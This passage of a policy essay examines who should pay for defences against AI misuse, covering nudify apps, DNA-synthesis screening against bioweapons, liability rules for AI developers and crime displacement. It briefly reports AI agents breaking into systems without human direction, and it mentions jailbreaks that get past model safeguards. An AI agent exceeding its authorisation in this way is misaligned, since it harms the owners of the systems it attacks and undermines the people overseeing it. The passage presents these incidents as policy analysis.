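Critics of the 48-hour rule fear that platforms will remove lawful pictures. A platform that wrongly keeps a picture risks $53,088, while the law protects one that wrongly removes a picture in good faith. Even if only one request in a hundred were valid, the expected penalty for ignoring a request would be

0.01 × $53,088 ≈ $531

which is more than almost any post earns. Weak enforcement lowers this figure, but the incentive is still to remove first. People could abuse the rule to suppress satire or reporting that includes nudity. The person requesting removal must sign a statement that the picture is non-consensual, and the rule covers only intimate pictures, which limits the problem. A right of appeal for the person who posted the picture would limit it further. For a victim, two days can already be long enough for a whole school to see the picture.

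Banning software that can draw a naked body can also prevent its lawful uses in art and medicine. In July 2026 xAI sued to block Minnesota's ban on nudification technology, arguing that it violates free speech. Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, considers such apps indefensible but thinks the law is far too broad. The EU's rule is narrower, since it depends on whether an identifiable person consented. Prosecuting users restricts lawful speech the least. According to Masnick, police have arrested several people for making child abuse images with Grok, in some cases after reports from X. But police often can't find users who post on anonymous forums.

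The hardest objection is that no company can recall an open-weight image model. Ding and colleagues report that people have made tens of thousands of altered versions of such models to produce these pictures. At least two of the nudify sites said they used Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Someone who runs a model on their own computer needs no app store or payment service. But that takes more effort than uploading a portrait to a website, and the ten largest sites get 38 million visits a month, which suggests that most of their users are unwilling to make that effort.

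## Synthetic DNA and pandemic defence

A sexual deepfake harms the person the abuser chose, but a dangerous virus would spread from its first victims to people the attacker had never heard of. A burglar who meets a good lock can try the house next door, whereas someone who can't catch a virus can't pass it on, so protecting one person also protects the people around them. An attacker might start the epidemic in a less protected city, but it would soon threaten better protected cities too.

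### Why private buyers provide too little

Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't reduce what is left for others, and people who don't pay still benefit. Early detection of epidemics is an example. A laboratory that tests a city's sewage for new viruses helps every resident, and serving one more resident costs almost nothing.

Early detection is valuable because epidemics grow exponentially. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to 2^7 = 128 new cases in the seventh round of infection and 2^10 = 1,024 in the tenth. Health officials who notice the outbreak three rounds earlier therefore face an eighth as many new cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that the laboratory providing this warning costs $2 million a year and that each of a million residents values the warning at $10 a year. The laboratory is then worth five times its cost, but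 no resident would pay for it alone, and each can hope that the others will.

Vaccines, stockpiles and clean indoor air are only partly public goods. Two people can't use the same dose or mask. But the research behind a vaccine benefits everyone who needs the vaccine, and vaccinated people are often less likely to infect others. A stockpile of masks can keep a hospital open for patients who never wear one. A restaurant owner who installs air filters pays the whole cost, but much of the benefit goes to guests and the people they live with. As with the hidden car tracker, buyers who consider only their own benefit will buy too little.

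### How much AI helps a beginner

The need for extra defence depends partly on how much AI helps attackers with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, they spent eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading AI models without their safety filters.

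Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. There were some signs of a benefit, as more people in the AI group reached 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, but the plausible range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, which would mean no effect. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

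The trial is the best public evidence on what beginners can do with AI, but the models it tested are well over a year old, and it provides little evidence about trained biologists. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has since found that models had become better at answering biology questions, though they still struggled to complete a full design task.

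Anthropic has two thresholds for this risk, a lower one for known types of chemical and biological weapon and a higher one for novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that tests for these abilities would reveal a sudden jump before it happened.

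### How suppliers check orders

Biologists routinely order custom-made DNA from specialist companies. Someone who wanted to build a virus from its published genetic code would usually have to do the same, which makes the supplier a gatekeeper. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the American think tank IFP, reports that its authors and their research partners assessed more than 200 other places to intervene and found none as promising.

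A supplier can check both the order and the customer. Software compares the requested sequence with a database of dangerous ones, and a specialist examines any match. Staff also confirm the customer's identity and employer, and ask whether the order has a plausible scientific purpose. If doubts remain, the supplier can refuse the order and report it.

The software is cheap, and some of it is free, but human work costs more. According to a study that IFP cites, checking a customer cost $14.04 by hand and $1.18 with help from AI. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210, so the manual check adds between 7% and 20% to a new customer's first order, and the AI-assisted one adds less than 2%. Flagged orders cost more to handle. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) assumes €100 for each, though RAND expects the true figure to be lower.

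Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, found that uncertainty may cost more than the checks. Nearly all the suppliers and scientists they interviewed said the biggest cost came from not knowing how much screening was enough. The three authors favour a legal requirement, but their finding is plausible, because a supplier that knows the standard can stop spending once it meets it, and a scientist can prepare the right documents in advance.

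### Orders that go to less careful suppliers

Screening DNA orders creates an externality, because the supplier pays for it and the whole world benefits. IFP knows of no case in which anyone used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so a supplier may see little danger in skipping the checks. A supplier that skips them can deliver faster and charge less. RAND warns that customers may move their orders to such suppliers, or to countries with weaker rules.

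Honest customers can cause this displacement between gatekeepers by looking for lower prices. Researchers told Hovde and colleagues that American biotechnology companies were sending more of their cheap bulk orders to China. At the time, only one Chinese supplier had declared that it followed the American government's screening framework, though others may have screened without saying so. Still, each order that moves to get a lower price makes screening harder to afford for the companies that do it.

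Nobody knows how much of the market screening covers. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen, has claimed since 2009 that they represent about 80% of the market, but RAND notes that the figure remains unverified. *Competitive Compliance* estimates that 20% of orders go unscreened, which may be the consortium's figure subtracted from 100%. On a list of 1,000 suppliers in 81 countries, 69 are known to screen and 16 are known not to. The practices of the rest are mostly unknown. Five large companies, all consortium members, take 45% to 50% of worldwide revenue, so screening probably covers at least half of sales even if most companies don't screen.

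If security depended on the weakest link, one careless supplier would be enough to defeat all the others. IFP disputes this, on the ground that an attacker who can't tell which suppliers screen may be caught or give up. In a simplified version of its model, a share c of suppliers screen, and screening catches a dangerous order with probability e. An attacker who picks a supplier at random succeeds with probability

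1 − c × e

With c at 0.8 and e at 0.9, close to IFP's targets for 2030, this chance is 28%. For an attacker who can try three times, it rises to 1 − 0.72³ ≈ 63%. If the first supplier to refuse an order also reports it, and the police act, the chance stays at 28%, so reporting matters about as much as refusing.

IFP compares this uncertainty to LoJack, the hidden car tracker. The comparison is too favourable, because professional car thieves take the risk many times, whereas a biological attacker may need only one order to get through. Secrecy is also hard to combine with rules that tell laboratories where to buy, since a list of approved suppliers shows an attacker which ones to avoid.

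### Rules in the United States, Britain and the EU

RAND estimated what three kinds of rule would be worth in the EU. Each resembles the approach of a different government:

| Rule | Closest example | Estimated net benefit to the EU per year |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | Britain, since 2024 | €193 million |
| Condition of public research funding | United States, since November 2026 | €1.1 billion |
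| Legal duty | EU proposal of December 2025 | €4.6 billion |

The American policy dates from 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, laboratories with federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders, verify customers and keep records for at least eight years. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will test suppliers, which under the previous framework had only to declare that they screened orders.

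Privately funded buyers are exempt, so a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress would require screening across the whole market. The policy also covers machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, but only new ones, just as the British agreement on steering locks covered only new cars. It does encourage manufacturers to take back existing machines.

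Suppliers initially pay for the checks, but they can raise their prices. Taxpayers then bear part of the cost, because many customers rely on federal grants. Others have to do unpaid work. NIST has not received enough money for its new duties, according to 王's (2026) summary of *Science* magazine's reporting, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, expects a lot of extra work for biosafety officers at research institutions.

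Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that the policy may also lead foreign companies to adopt screening to keep their American customers. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a better screening tool for this reason under the earlier framework. Rules tied to a large market can therefore shift orders towards careful suppliers as well as away from them.

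British suppliers of synthetic DNA have only guidance on screening. In August 2026 ministers were considering making screening a legal duty, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). The EU's proposed Biotech Act would require screening, but governments and the European Parliament were still negotiating it when RAND completed its study.

RAND calculates that a legal duty in the EU would bring €6 in benefits for every €1 of cost. This ratio and the net benefit imply a cost of about €0.9 billion a year, roughly as much as the EU's entire market for synthetic DNA. Suppliers could hardly spend all their revenue on checks, so most of the estimated cost must fall on laboratories, largely as research that they delay, abandon or move abroad. RAND considers its cost estimates cautious. The benefits are even less certain, because they depend on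 how likely a rare disaster is and how often screening would prevent it. Sentinel Bio, a charity that promotes screening, helped fund the study and employs the people who wrote IFP's report.

### Sources of money for wider defence

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. The requirement would fall on DNA companies rather than AI companies, but leaders of American DNA companies also signed, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Careful suppliers would gain from a rule that also bound their competitors.

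A duty on suppliers can pay for screening but not for much else. IFP points out that American air passengers pay $5.60 per one-way trip towards airport security, about 2% of the average domestic fare. Hovde and colleagues put the American DNA synthesis market at $1.6 billion in 2024, so a 2% charge would raise

0.02 × $1.6 billion = $32 million a year

That would pay for many customer checks, but it would not go far towards new vaccines or a national stockpile.

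Britain is combining taxes with help from AI developers. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announces a non-profit laboratory to work on early detection, vaccines and treatments. The government is providing £100 million. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access to models and technical support. As with Anthropic's credits for defenders against hacking, the companies' figures probably overstate what they give up. Credits can speed up vaccine design, but they can't pay for clinical trials or a stockpile of masks. *Großbritannien gibt 720 Millionen Euro gegen KI-Risiken aus, am meisten für Biosicherheit* (Dobler, 2026) puts British spending against AI risks at about €720 million, most of it for biosecurity.

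Developers have also offered tools and philanthropic money. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes an experimental Google DeepMind watermark that could help DNA suppliers recognise AI-designed proteins. In October 2025 the foundation that controls OpenAI pledged $25 billion to health research and protection against AI's risks, which cover much more than pandemics. Donors can act faster than legislatures, but a detection network needs money every year, and donors can change their priorities.

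Taxes suit public goods better, because everyone benefits and nobody can leave others to pay. Kapoor and Narayanan's call for public investment in resilience is most convincing here. But voters rarely notice when officials prevent an epidemic, and governments tend to lose interest between emergencies.

### Charging AI developers for a risk with several causes

The main argument against charging AI developers is that pandemics also come from nature, and could come from laboratory accidents, states or skilled people working without AI. Esvelt estimates that about 30,000 people can already assemble a virus capable of causing a pandemic. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness whether the next outbreak is natural or deliberate. If developers had to fund all of this, their customers would pay for protection against diseases unrelated to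 AI. The developers' models may also help scientists develop vaccines faster.

A fairer charge would cover only the risk that AI adds. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of a severe pandemic is 2% without AI and 2.5% with it. AI then accounts for a fifth of the risk, so developers might pay a fifth of the cost of defence. They could reply that a detection network worth building at 2% would have cost the same without them, and that they owe only for extra defences that become worthwhile when the risk rises to 2.5%. But under that rule, people would get no compensation for any added risk that the extra defences failed to remove.

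Both methods need an estimate of AI's contribution, which nobody has. The results of the trial with novices could mean either no effect or a substantial one, and the trial tested old models. A fixed charge would also give developers no reason to be careful unless those with better safeguards paid less.

If AI developers are to contribute, most of their money has to come before an attack, when it can still pay for detection and vaccines, rather than after misuse has been proven. Covid-19 cost the American economy trillions of dollars, more than any developer could pay after a comparable disaster, and investigators might never learn which model an attacker had used, if any.

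## Proposals to make AI developers pay for misuse

No AI developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic, but most could easily pay for the damage done when a criminal uses their model to hack a dental practice. Under current law, the practice would have little chance of making the developer pay. Several American politicians want to change this, and the EU has already made some claims easier.

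### What a victim has to prove today

Suppose a criminal uses an AI agent to lock a dental practice's records, and the practice loses $40,000 in income while it is shut. The criminal is anonymous and probably abroad, so the practice sues the agent's developer for negligence. The practice has to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care and was careless, that this carelessness caused the harm, and that the law compensates this kind of harm.

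It is uncertain whether the developer owed the practice a duty of care, because the two never dealt with each other. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that developers owe a duty to their customers and may owe one to other people too. Courts are often reluctant to make one party protect another from criminals, and New York's highest court was reluctant to require this of gun makers. But *Operational Agency* (2026) points out that a manufacturer must design against reasonably foreseeable misuse, and developers would struggle to argue that hacking is unforeseeable when they publish warnings about it.

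To show that the developer was careless, the practice has to name something a reasonable developer would have done. Common standards for testing models and bringing in outside auditors are only now emerging. Ryan Calo, a law professor interviewed in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks this makes negligence harder to prove. He still expects negligence law to push developers towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

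Causation is the hardest part. The developer can argue that the criminal's own decision broke the chain of causation, especially if the criminal had to jailbreak the model. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow this defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks, since otherwise a developer could install weak safeguards and blame whoever got past them. American courts often reject the defence when the defendant should have taken precautions against that very kind of crime. Even then, the practice must show which model the criminal used and that the attack would have failed without it. The developer may have records of this, but the practice has to know whom to sue before it can demand them.

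The practice could prove all this and still lose the case, because it lost only income. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that in most of the United States, liability for faulty products covers injury and property damage but not purely economic loss. Many states limit negligence claims similarly. A patient whose condition worsened because hackers had shut down a hospital would have a better claim than the dentist.

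### Care, chance and loss

Under strict liability, the practice would not have to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care or was careless. It would still have to prove causation and show that the law covers its kind of damage, so two of the four obstacles, including the hardest, would remain.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for carelessness that lawyers still use. A party is careless if it omits a precaution for which

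B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the chance of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that misuse of a hosted model could cause other people a loss of $50 million, and that its developer can take two precautions:

| Precautions | Yearly cost | Chance of the loss | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $5 million | $5 million |
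| Monitoring of users | $1 million | 4% | $2 million | $3 million |
| Monitoring and a new safety test | $1.5 million | 2% | $1 million | $2.5 million |

A developer that skips the monitoring is careless, because $1 million would have reduced the expected loss by $3 million. The new test is also worth buying, since it costs $500,000 and reduces the expected loss by $1 million. But if only the developer's own researchers know about the test, no court will call the developer careless for leaving it out. Under negligence, the developer can therefore stop at monitoring and leave victims to bear the remaining $2 million. Strict liability would make the developer bear that loss too, which gives it a reason to buy the test.

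Strict liability also affects whether the developer offers the model at all. If the model brings in $2 million a year before these costs, the developer makes a profit under negligence but a loss under strict liability, and will withdraw it. Withdrawal is a good result if the model is worth only $2 million to its customers, but it destroys more value than it saves if the model is worth $5 million to them. Because a developer collects only part of the benefit from its product but pays for all the harm under strict liability, the rule discourages any product with a thin profit margin, including some worth far more to their users than the harm they cause.

 

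Calo doubts that courts will impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if the courts consider AI socially useful. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks they have grounds to do so. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The law makes people pay for any injuries these activities cause, because the activities are uncommon and remain dangerous even when people are careful. Using AI is now common, so the comparison works only if the dangerous activity is developing the largest models, which few companies do.

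Strict liability could also discourage safeguards, depending on how courts define a defect. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, explains that American law treats a product as malfunctioning when it departs from what its maker intended. If a developer adds a filter to block harmful content, every harmful answer that gets through is a malfunction, however good the filter, whereas a developer with no filter avoids this liability. Geistfeld calls this disadvantage a "perfection tax" and would instead ask whether the safeguard was more dangerous than consumers would expect after an adequate warning. That test works for customers, but not for third parties who never saw the warning, such as a dentist attacked by someone using the model.

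### The American debate in autumn 2026

Making developers liable has support inside the Trump administration, which otherwise opposes most new rules for AI. According to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that holding developers "liable for what they build and generate" was the surest route to safety. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, think existing liability law would work better than new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that there are few precedents on how careful developers must be or how to divide responsibility between a developer and a user.

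Most of this debate was about agents that had broken into systems without any criminal telling them to. Those cases are simpler in that no criminal's decision contributed to the harm, but harder because the main American hacking law requires intent. Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

In a Fortune newsletter, *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) links the growing interest in strict liability to these incidents and to the companies' own warnings of a major cyberattack. Kahn also cautions that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses, because a developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to sell the finished service itself. The Conversation's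 *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that the rule would move risk from society to the companies that expect to earn vast revenues.

Members of Congress have proposed several versions:

| Proposal | When a developer would be liable |
|---|---|
| Bill by senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy | If it fails to put reasonable limits on its models' hacking skills |
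| Draft CLAIM Act by Representative Lori Trahan | For harm its agents cause, even if it took reasonable care |
| AI LEAD Act by senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley | For defective design, failure to warn or a broken promise about the product |

The Hawley–Murphy bill deals most directly with misuse. It would also make users liable, and Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that the liability could be criminal as well as civil. *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 30 September, Paul Ohm of Georgetown University urged Congress to adopt strict liability, while most of Hawley's fellow Republicans worried about falling behind China. Democrats won both chambers in November and plan to introduce bills on testing and liability after they take control in January, according to *Democrats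 Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026).

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI, has written a strict-liability bill for states to copy, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). The bill would apply when a model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It would exempt ordinary users and businesses that build on a model. Most of the fraud and hacking that AI has made cheap would fall below these thresholds.

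Courts have said little about crimes that people commit with AI. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let a product-liability claim against a chatbot's developer proceed, but that case concerned harm to a user. Ashley St. Clair's lawsuit over Grok's sexual pictures is closer to a misuse case, because other people asked for the pictures. According to the National Law Review, the lawsuit relies on ordinary product-liability claims much like those in the AI LEAD Act.

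### The EU's new product rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member countries must apply from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. It covers products that reach the market after that date. It exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply outside any commercial activity.

A victim must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, but not that the producer was careless. According to a guide by Inhumain, courts can presume a defect or a causal link when proof would be excessively difficult, and someone who substantially modifies a model can count as its producer. The directive weakens the defence that a criminal broke the chain of causation, because the producer still owes full compensation if a defect and a third party's act together cause the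 harm. But a model that writes a persuasive letter for a fraudster may not be defective.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to private property or data. Someone who develops depression after a sexual deepfake might have a case, but someone who sends their savings to a fraudster would not, because the loss is purely financial.

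These rules don't cover business losses because the EU designed them for consumers, who cannot negotiate with a manufacturer. The EU leaves businesses to protect themselves through contracts, insurance and national law. This makes sense when a company buys faulty software, but the dental practice has no contract with the developer whose model a hacker used. In 2025, the European Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over careless use of AI.

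### Whether the developer is the cheapest cost avoider

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea of the cheapest cost avoider in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He wanted the law to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. In later work with Jon Hirschoff, he suggested that courts should not calculate the right precaution themselves, as Hand's test requires. They should find the party best placed to weigh the costs and act on the answer, and make that party pay. For AI misuse, the answer depends on what the developer can see:

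| Misuse | What the developer can do | Who else can act |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks a hosted tool to undress a woman in a photograph | Refuse, at little cost to honest users | Hardly anyone, before the picture exists |
| A user directs a hosted agent to attack hundreds of websites | Notice the pattern and close the account | Software makers and website hosts |
| A user asks for a polite letter about new bank details | Very little, since honest firms send the same letter | Banks, by checking names and delaying payments |
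| A criminal runs a downloaded model at home | Nothing after release | Banks, software makers and other gatekeepers |

In the first case, the developer is clearly the cheapest cost avoider, as X showed when it cut Grok's output of such pictures within days. In the second, the developer is at least one of the cheapest, because stopping one attacker protects every target, though attackers can split the work among several accounts. In the third, the bank is better placed than the developer to prevent the harm. In the fourth, the developer could have prevented the harm only when it was deciding whether to publish the model.

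Cato argues that users are usually the "cheapest cost avoiders", meaning those who can prevent the harm at the least expense. Its example is a bill that would have made AI providers liable when their customers broke securities law. A brokerage has lawyers who know what it is doing, whereas a provider would have to guard against every possible violation by every customer. This argument is convincing for a brokerage that wants to obey the law, but not for a fraudster, who could prevent the harm at no expense by not committing fraud but doesn't want to.

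a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* proposes that courts presume the user liable unless the developer is clearly at fault, for example because it designed a product for wrongdoing. a16z is a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, so it would benefit from this rule. It accepts that developers can change a model more easily than users can, but argues that the changes would be too broad. To bring the risk near zero, a developer might refuse whole categories of questions and make the product much less useful.

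Calabresi's test doesn't require the risk to be near zero, though. A developer that had to pay for misuse would add restrictions only while they cost it less than the harm they prevented. But it might count its own lost sales and not everything its users lost because of the restrictions. a16z also wants more money for enforcement against users, which is sensible, but taxpayers would pay for it and many of the criminals are beyond the reach of law enforcement.

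In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Weil replied to a related argument from Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas. Frazier had supported a ten-year federal ban on state AI rules, partly because he thought norms for AI were too new for courts to apply. Weil warned that the ban would leave a regulatory vacuum. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Axios that the leading laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but companies hosting or deploying a model may deserve a share.

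### Measuring the harm that AI adds

Criminals committed fraud before AI, so here too a developer should arguably pay only for the extra harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI raises the number of email frauds against dental practices from 100 to 130 a year. The chance that AI caused any particular fraud is

30 ÷ 130 ≈ 23%

Civil courts generally require a cause to be more likely than not, so without further evidence all 130 victims would lose. If AI raised the number of victims to 250, the chance that it caused any given fraud would be 60%. All 250 victims could then win, and developers would pay for 100 frauds that would have happened anyway.

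A court could avoid both errors by awarding each victim 23% of the loss. California's Supreme Court did something similar in 1980, when it let women harmed by the drug DES recover from manufacturers in proportion to each manufacturer's market share. But if one developer accounted for 40% of the relevant AI use, a practice that had lost $2,000 would get about $185 from that developer, which isn't worth a lawsuit. Victims would have to sue together, or a regulator would have to act for them. If developers had to keep records from hosted models, those records could also settle individual cases.

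### Developers that cannot pay or cannot be reached

Liability may not influence a small developer, because the developer can lose only what it has. If a start-up with $5 million has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $500 million loss, the expected harm is $5 million a year. The start-up's expected payment is only $50,000 a year, so it has little reason to spend more than that on prevention.

When a developer cannot be made to pay, the money could come from compulsory insurance or from other companies. Under the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a deployer, meaning anyone who uses or operates the system, can be required to pay if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The deployer may then claim the money back from the developer, but this is little use if the developer is bankrupt. a16z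 wants each defendant to pay only in proportion to its own fault, which protects start-ups but leaves victims to bear any share that goes unpaid.

Holding deployers liable helps with open-weight models only when a company hosts them. If a hacker rents a Chinese model from an American cloud company, a victim can at least find that company. If the hacker runs the model at home, the hacker is the only deployer. The AI LEAD Act would make foreign developers name an American agent whom victims could sue, but it could do little to stop people from downloading the models.

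The Future of Life Institute's bill would make developers liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm from models they publish. Developers within reach of American courts would have a strong reason not to publish, or to test more carefully first. If users switched to Chinese models, the bill would mostly shift misuse to those models. It could still have some value while the best models from developers within the courts' reach were ahead of other models, but it would also deprive defenders of those better models.

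### Victims who take less care

A business that expects compensation may neglect its own security. Evidence from British bank refunds slightly eases this concern, but few customers there knew about the refund rule. Courts can reduce an award when the victim was careless. If the dental practice had ignored repeated advice to turn on a second login check, a court might cut its $40,000 compensation by a third.

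Tying compensation to reasonable precautions preserves victims' reason to take basic ones without requiring them to be experts. The rule is harder to apply when the reasonable precaution was unclear or expensive, and a large company can sustain a longer dispute over it than a small business such as a dental practice. Compensation would also rarely cover the lost time and disruption, so most victims would still prefer to avoid an attack.

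### Insurance, levies and mandatory standards

Insurance would ensure that money was available, and insurers could charge careless developers more. *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026) reports that insurers already ask AI companies for records of testing and human oversight. David Halbreich, a lawyer for policyholders, warned Zorz of gaps between policies when companies merge. Insurance also depends on developers being liable, since otherwise they would have nothing to insure against.

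Insurers struggle to price rare disasters, and one jailbreak could harm thousands of people at once. The nuclear industry shares a similar risk among its operators. Each large American reactor carries $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute to a pool of about $16 billion. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, suggests that such a scheme might eventually suit catastrophic AI risks, because liability alone gives managers only a weak reason to prevent them. For ordinary harms, Ball favours contracts between developers and customers. A reader objected that this does little for injured people who have no contract with the developer, as is the case for most victims of misuse.

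A levy on developers could pay these victims without requiring them to identify the model involved. American vaccine makers pay a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents, and the proceeds compensate people injured by vaccines, whether or not anyone was careless. a16z cites this programme to support limiting damages, but the programme combines its limits with a fund that pays victims. If AI companies had annual sales of $100 billion, a 1% levy would raise $1 billion a year, enough to refund half a million losses of $2,000 or to pay for protection in advance.

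The fund would still have to decide which losses involved AI, or pay for all fraud. The levy would reward careful developers only if its rate depended on test results or past incidents. A government could collect the levy from cloud companies that host foreign models, but not from people who run those models on their own hardware.

Mandatory standards avoid the need to trace each harm, because a regulator can act before anyone is hurt. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes talks about letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, considers liability alone inadequate and in some respects perverse, because society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks of their own models. A developer may avoid looking for dangers if the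 results could become evidence against it. Ramakrishnan wants the government or neutral experts to check that developers investigate properly.

However, standards can miss new kinds of misuse. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the EU's AI Act does not require companies deploying AI to anticipate new malicious uses of agents. Compliance also costs small firms proportionately more, and standards alone do not compensate victims.

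*Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) argues that different AI harms need different rules. This fits the differences in what developers can see. Strict liability is most useful for hosted models, where the developer has records and can keep improving its safeguards. Standards can govern the decision to publish a model, which no later lawsuit can reverse. A levy is better suited to the many small losses that nobody can trace, provided the fund doesn't require proof of AI's part in each one.

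## When protecting targets reduces harm and when it moves it

A levy on AI developers could pay for protection in advance, but protecting one business does little for the public if the attacker robs another instead. Some of the measures described so far reduced total harm, while others moved much of it to other targets. Which happened seems to depend on how many targets a measure covered, whether attackers could tell which targets were protected, and what else they could turn to.

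### The cases compared

| Protection | Who paid | What it covered | Could attackers tell? | Nearest alternative | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering locks, Britain | Buyers of new cars | New cars | Roughly, from the car's age | Older cars in the same street | Vehicle theft did not fall in the 1970s |
| Steering locks, West Germany | All car owners | Every car within about a year | Yes | Mopeds and motorcycles | Car theft fell, theft of two-wheelers rose |
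| Immobilisers, Netherlands | Buyers of new cars | New cars, later most cars | Roughly, from the number plate | Older cars | Fell, perhaps slowly at first |
| Burglar-resistant homes, Netherlands | Buyers of new homes | New homes | Hardly | Older homes, often some way off | Burglary fell, with no clear shift |
| LoJack, United States | Owners who chose it | About 2% of cars | No | None they could identify | Fell sharply |
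| LoJack, Mexico | Ford, later the owners | Some Ford models in four states | Yes, from the model | The same models in other states | Fell, though about 18% of prevented thefts moved |
| Kia and Hyundai update | The carmakers, plus owners' time | About half of the eligible cars | From a sticker that many ignored | Other makes, mostly with immobilisers | Fell, for several possible reasons |
| Chip cards, Britain | Banks and shops | Purchases in British shops | Yes | Foreign and online shops | Fell in shops, rose elsewhere |
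| Bank checks after the refund rule | Banks | Most domestic transfers | Partly | Foreign payments | Fell at first, but up to half may have moved abroad |
| Repair of PHP | Sponsors, volunteers, site owners | Sites that installed it | By trying | Sites that had not | No reports of mass exploitation |
| Limits on Grok | X | One tool | Yes | Nudify sites | Fell on X, unknown elsewhere |
| DNA screening | Suppliers and customers | Probably at least half of sales | Partly | Suppliers that do not screen | Unknown |

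Harm fell most clearly where criminals could not tell which targets were unprotected, as with LoJack in America, or where switching targets required something they lacked, as with thieves who knew only the one trick that worked on Kias. Crime moved more where criminals could easily switch to an equally good target, such as an older car or a foreign shop that accepted a copied card.

The choice of who paid also affected how many targets a measure covered, as the difference between German and British steering locks shows.

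Several cases fit this pattern badly. Mexican thieves could recognise the protected Fords and had plenty of other cars to steal, yet most of the prevented thefts did not reappear elsewhere. The Dutch building rule covered only new homes, but researchers found no clear shift to older ones. Almost every British card had a chip, but the chip did not protect the card's magnetic stripe, so coverage has to include every way of attacking a target as well as every target.

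Sexual deepfakes fit worst, because an abuser who wants a picture of one person can switch tools but not targets. Twelve cases are also too few to show which condition matters most.

### Ten businesses and ten attempts

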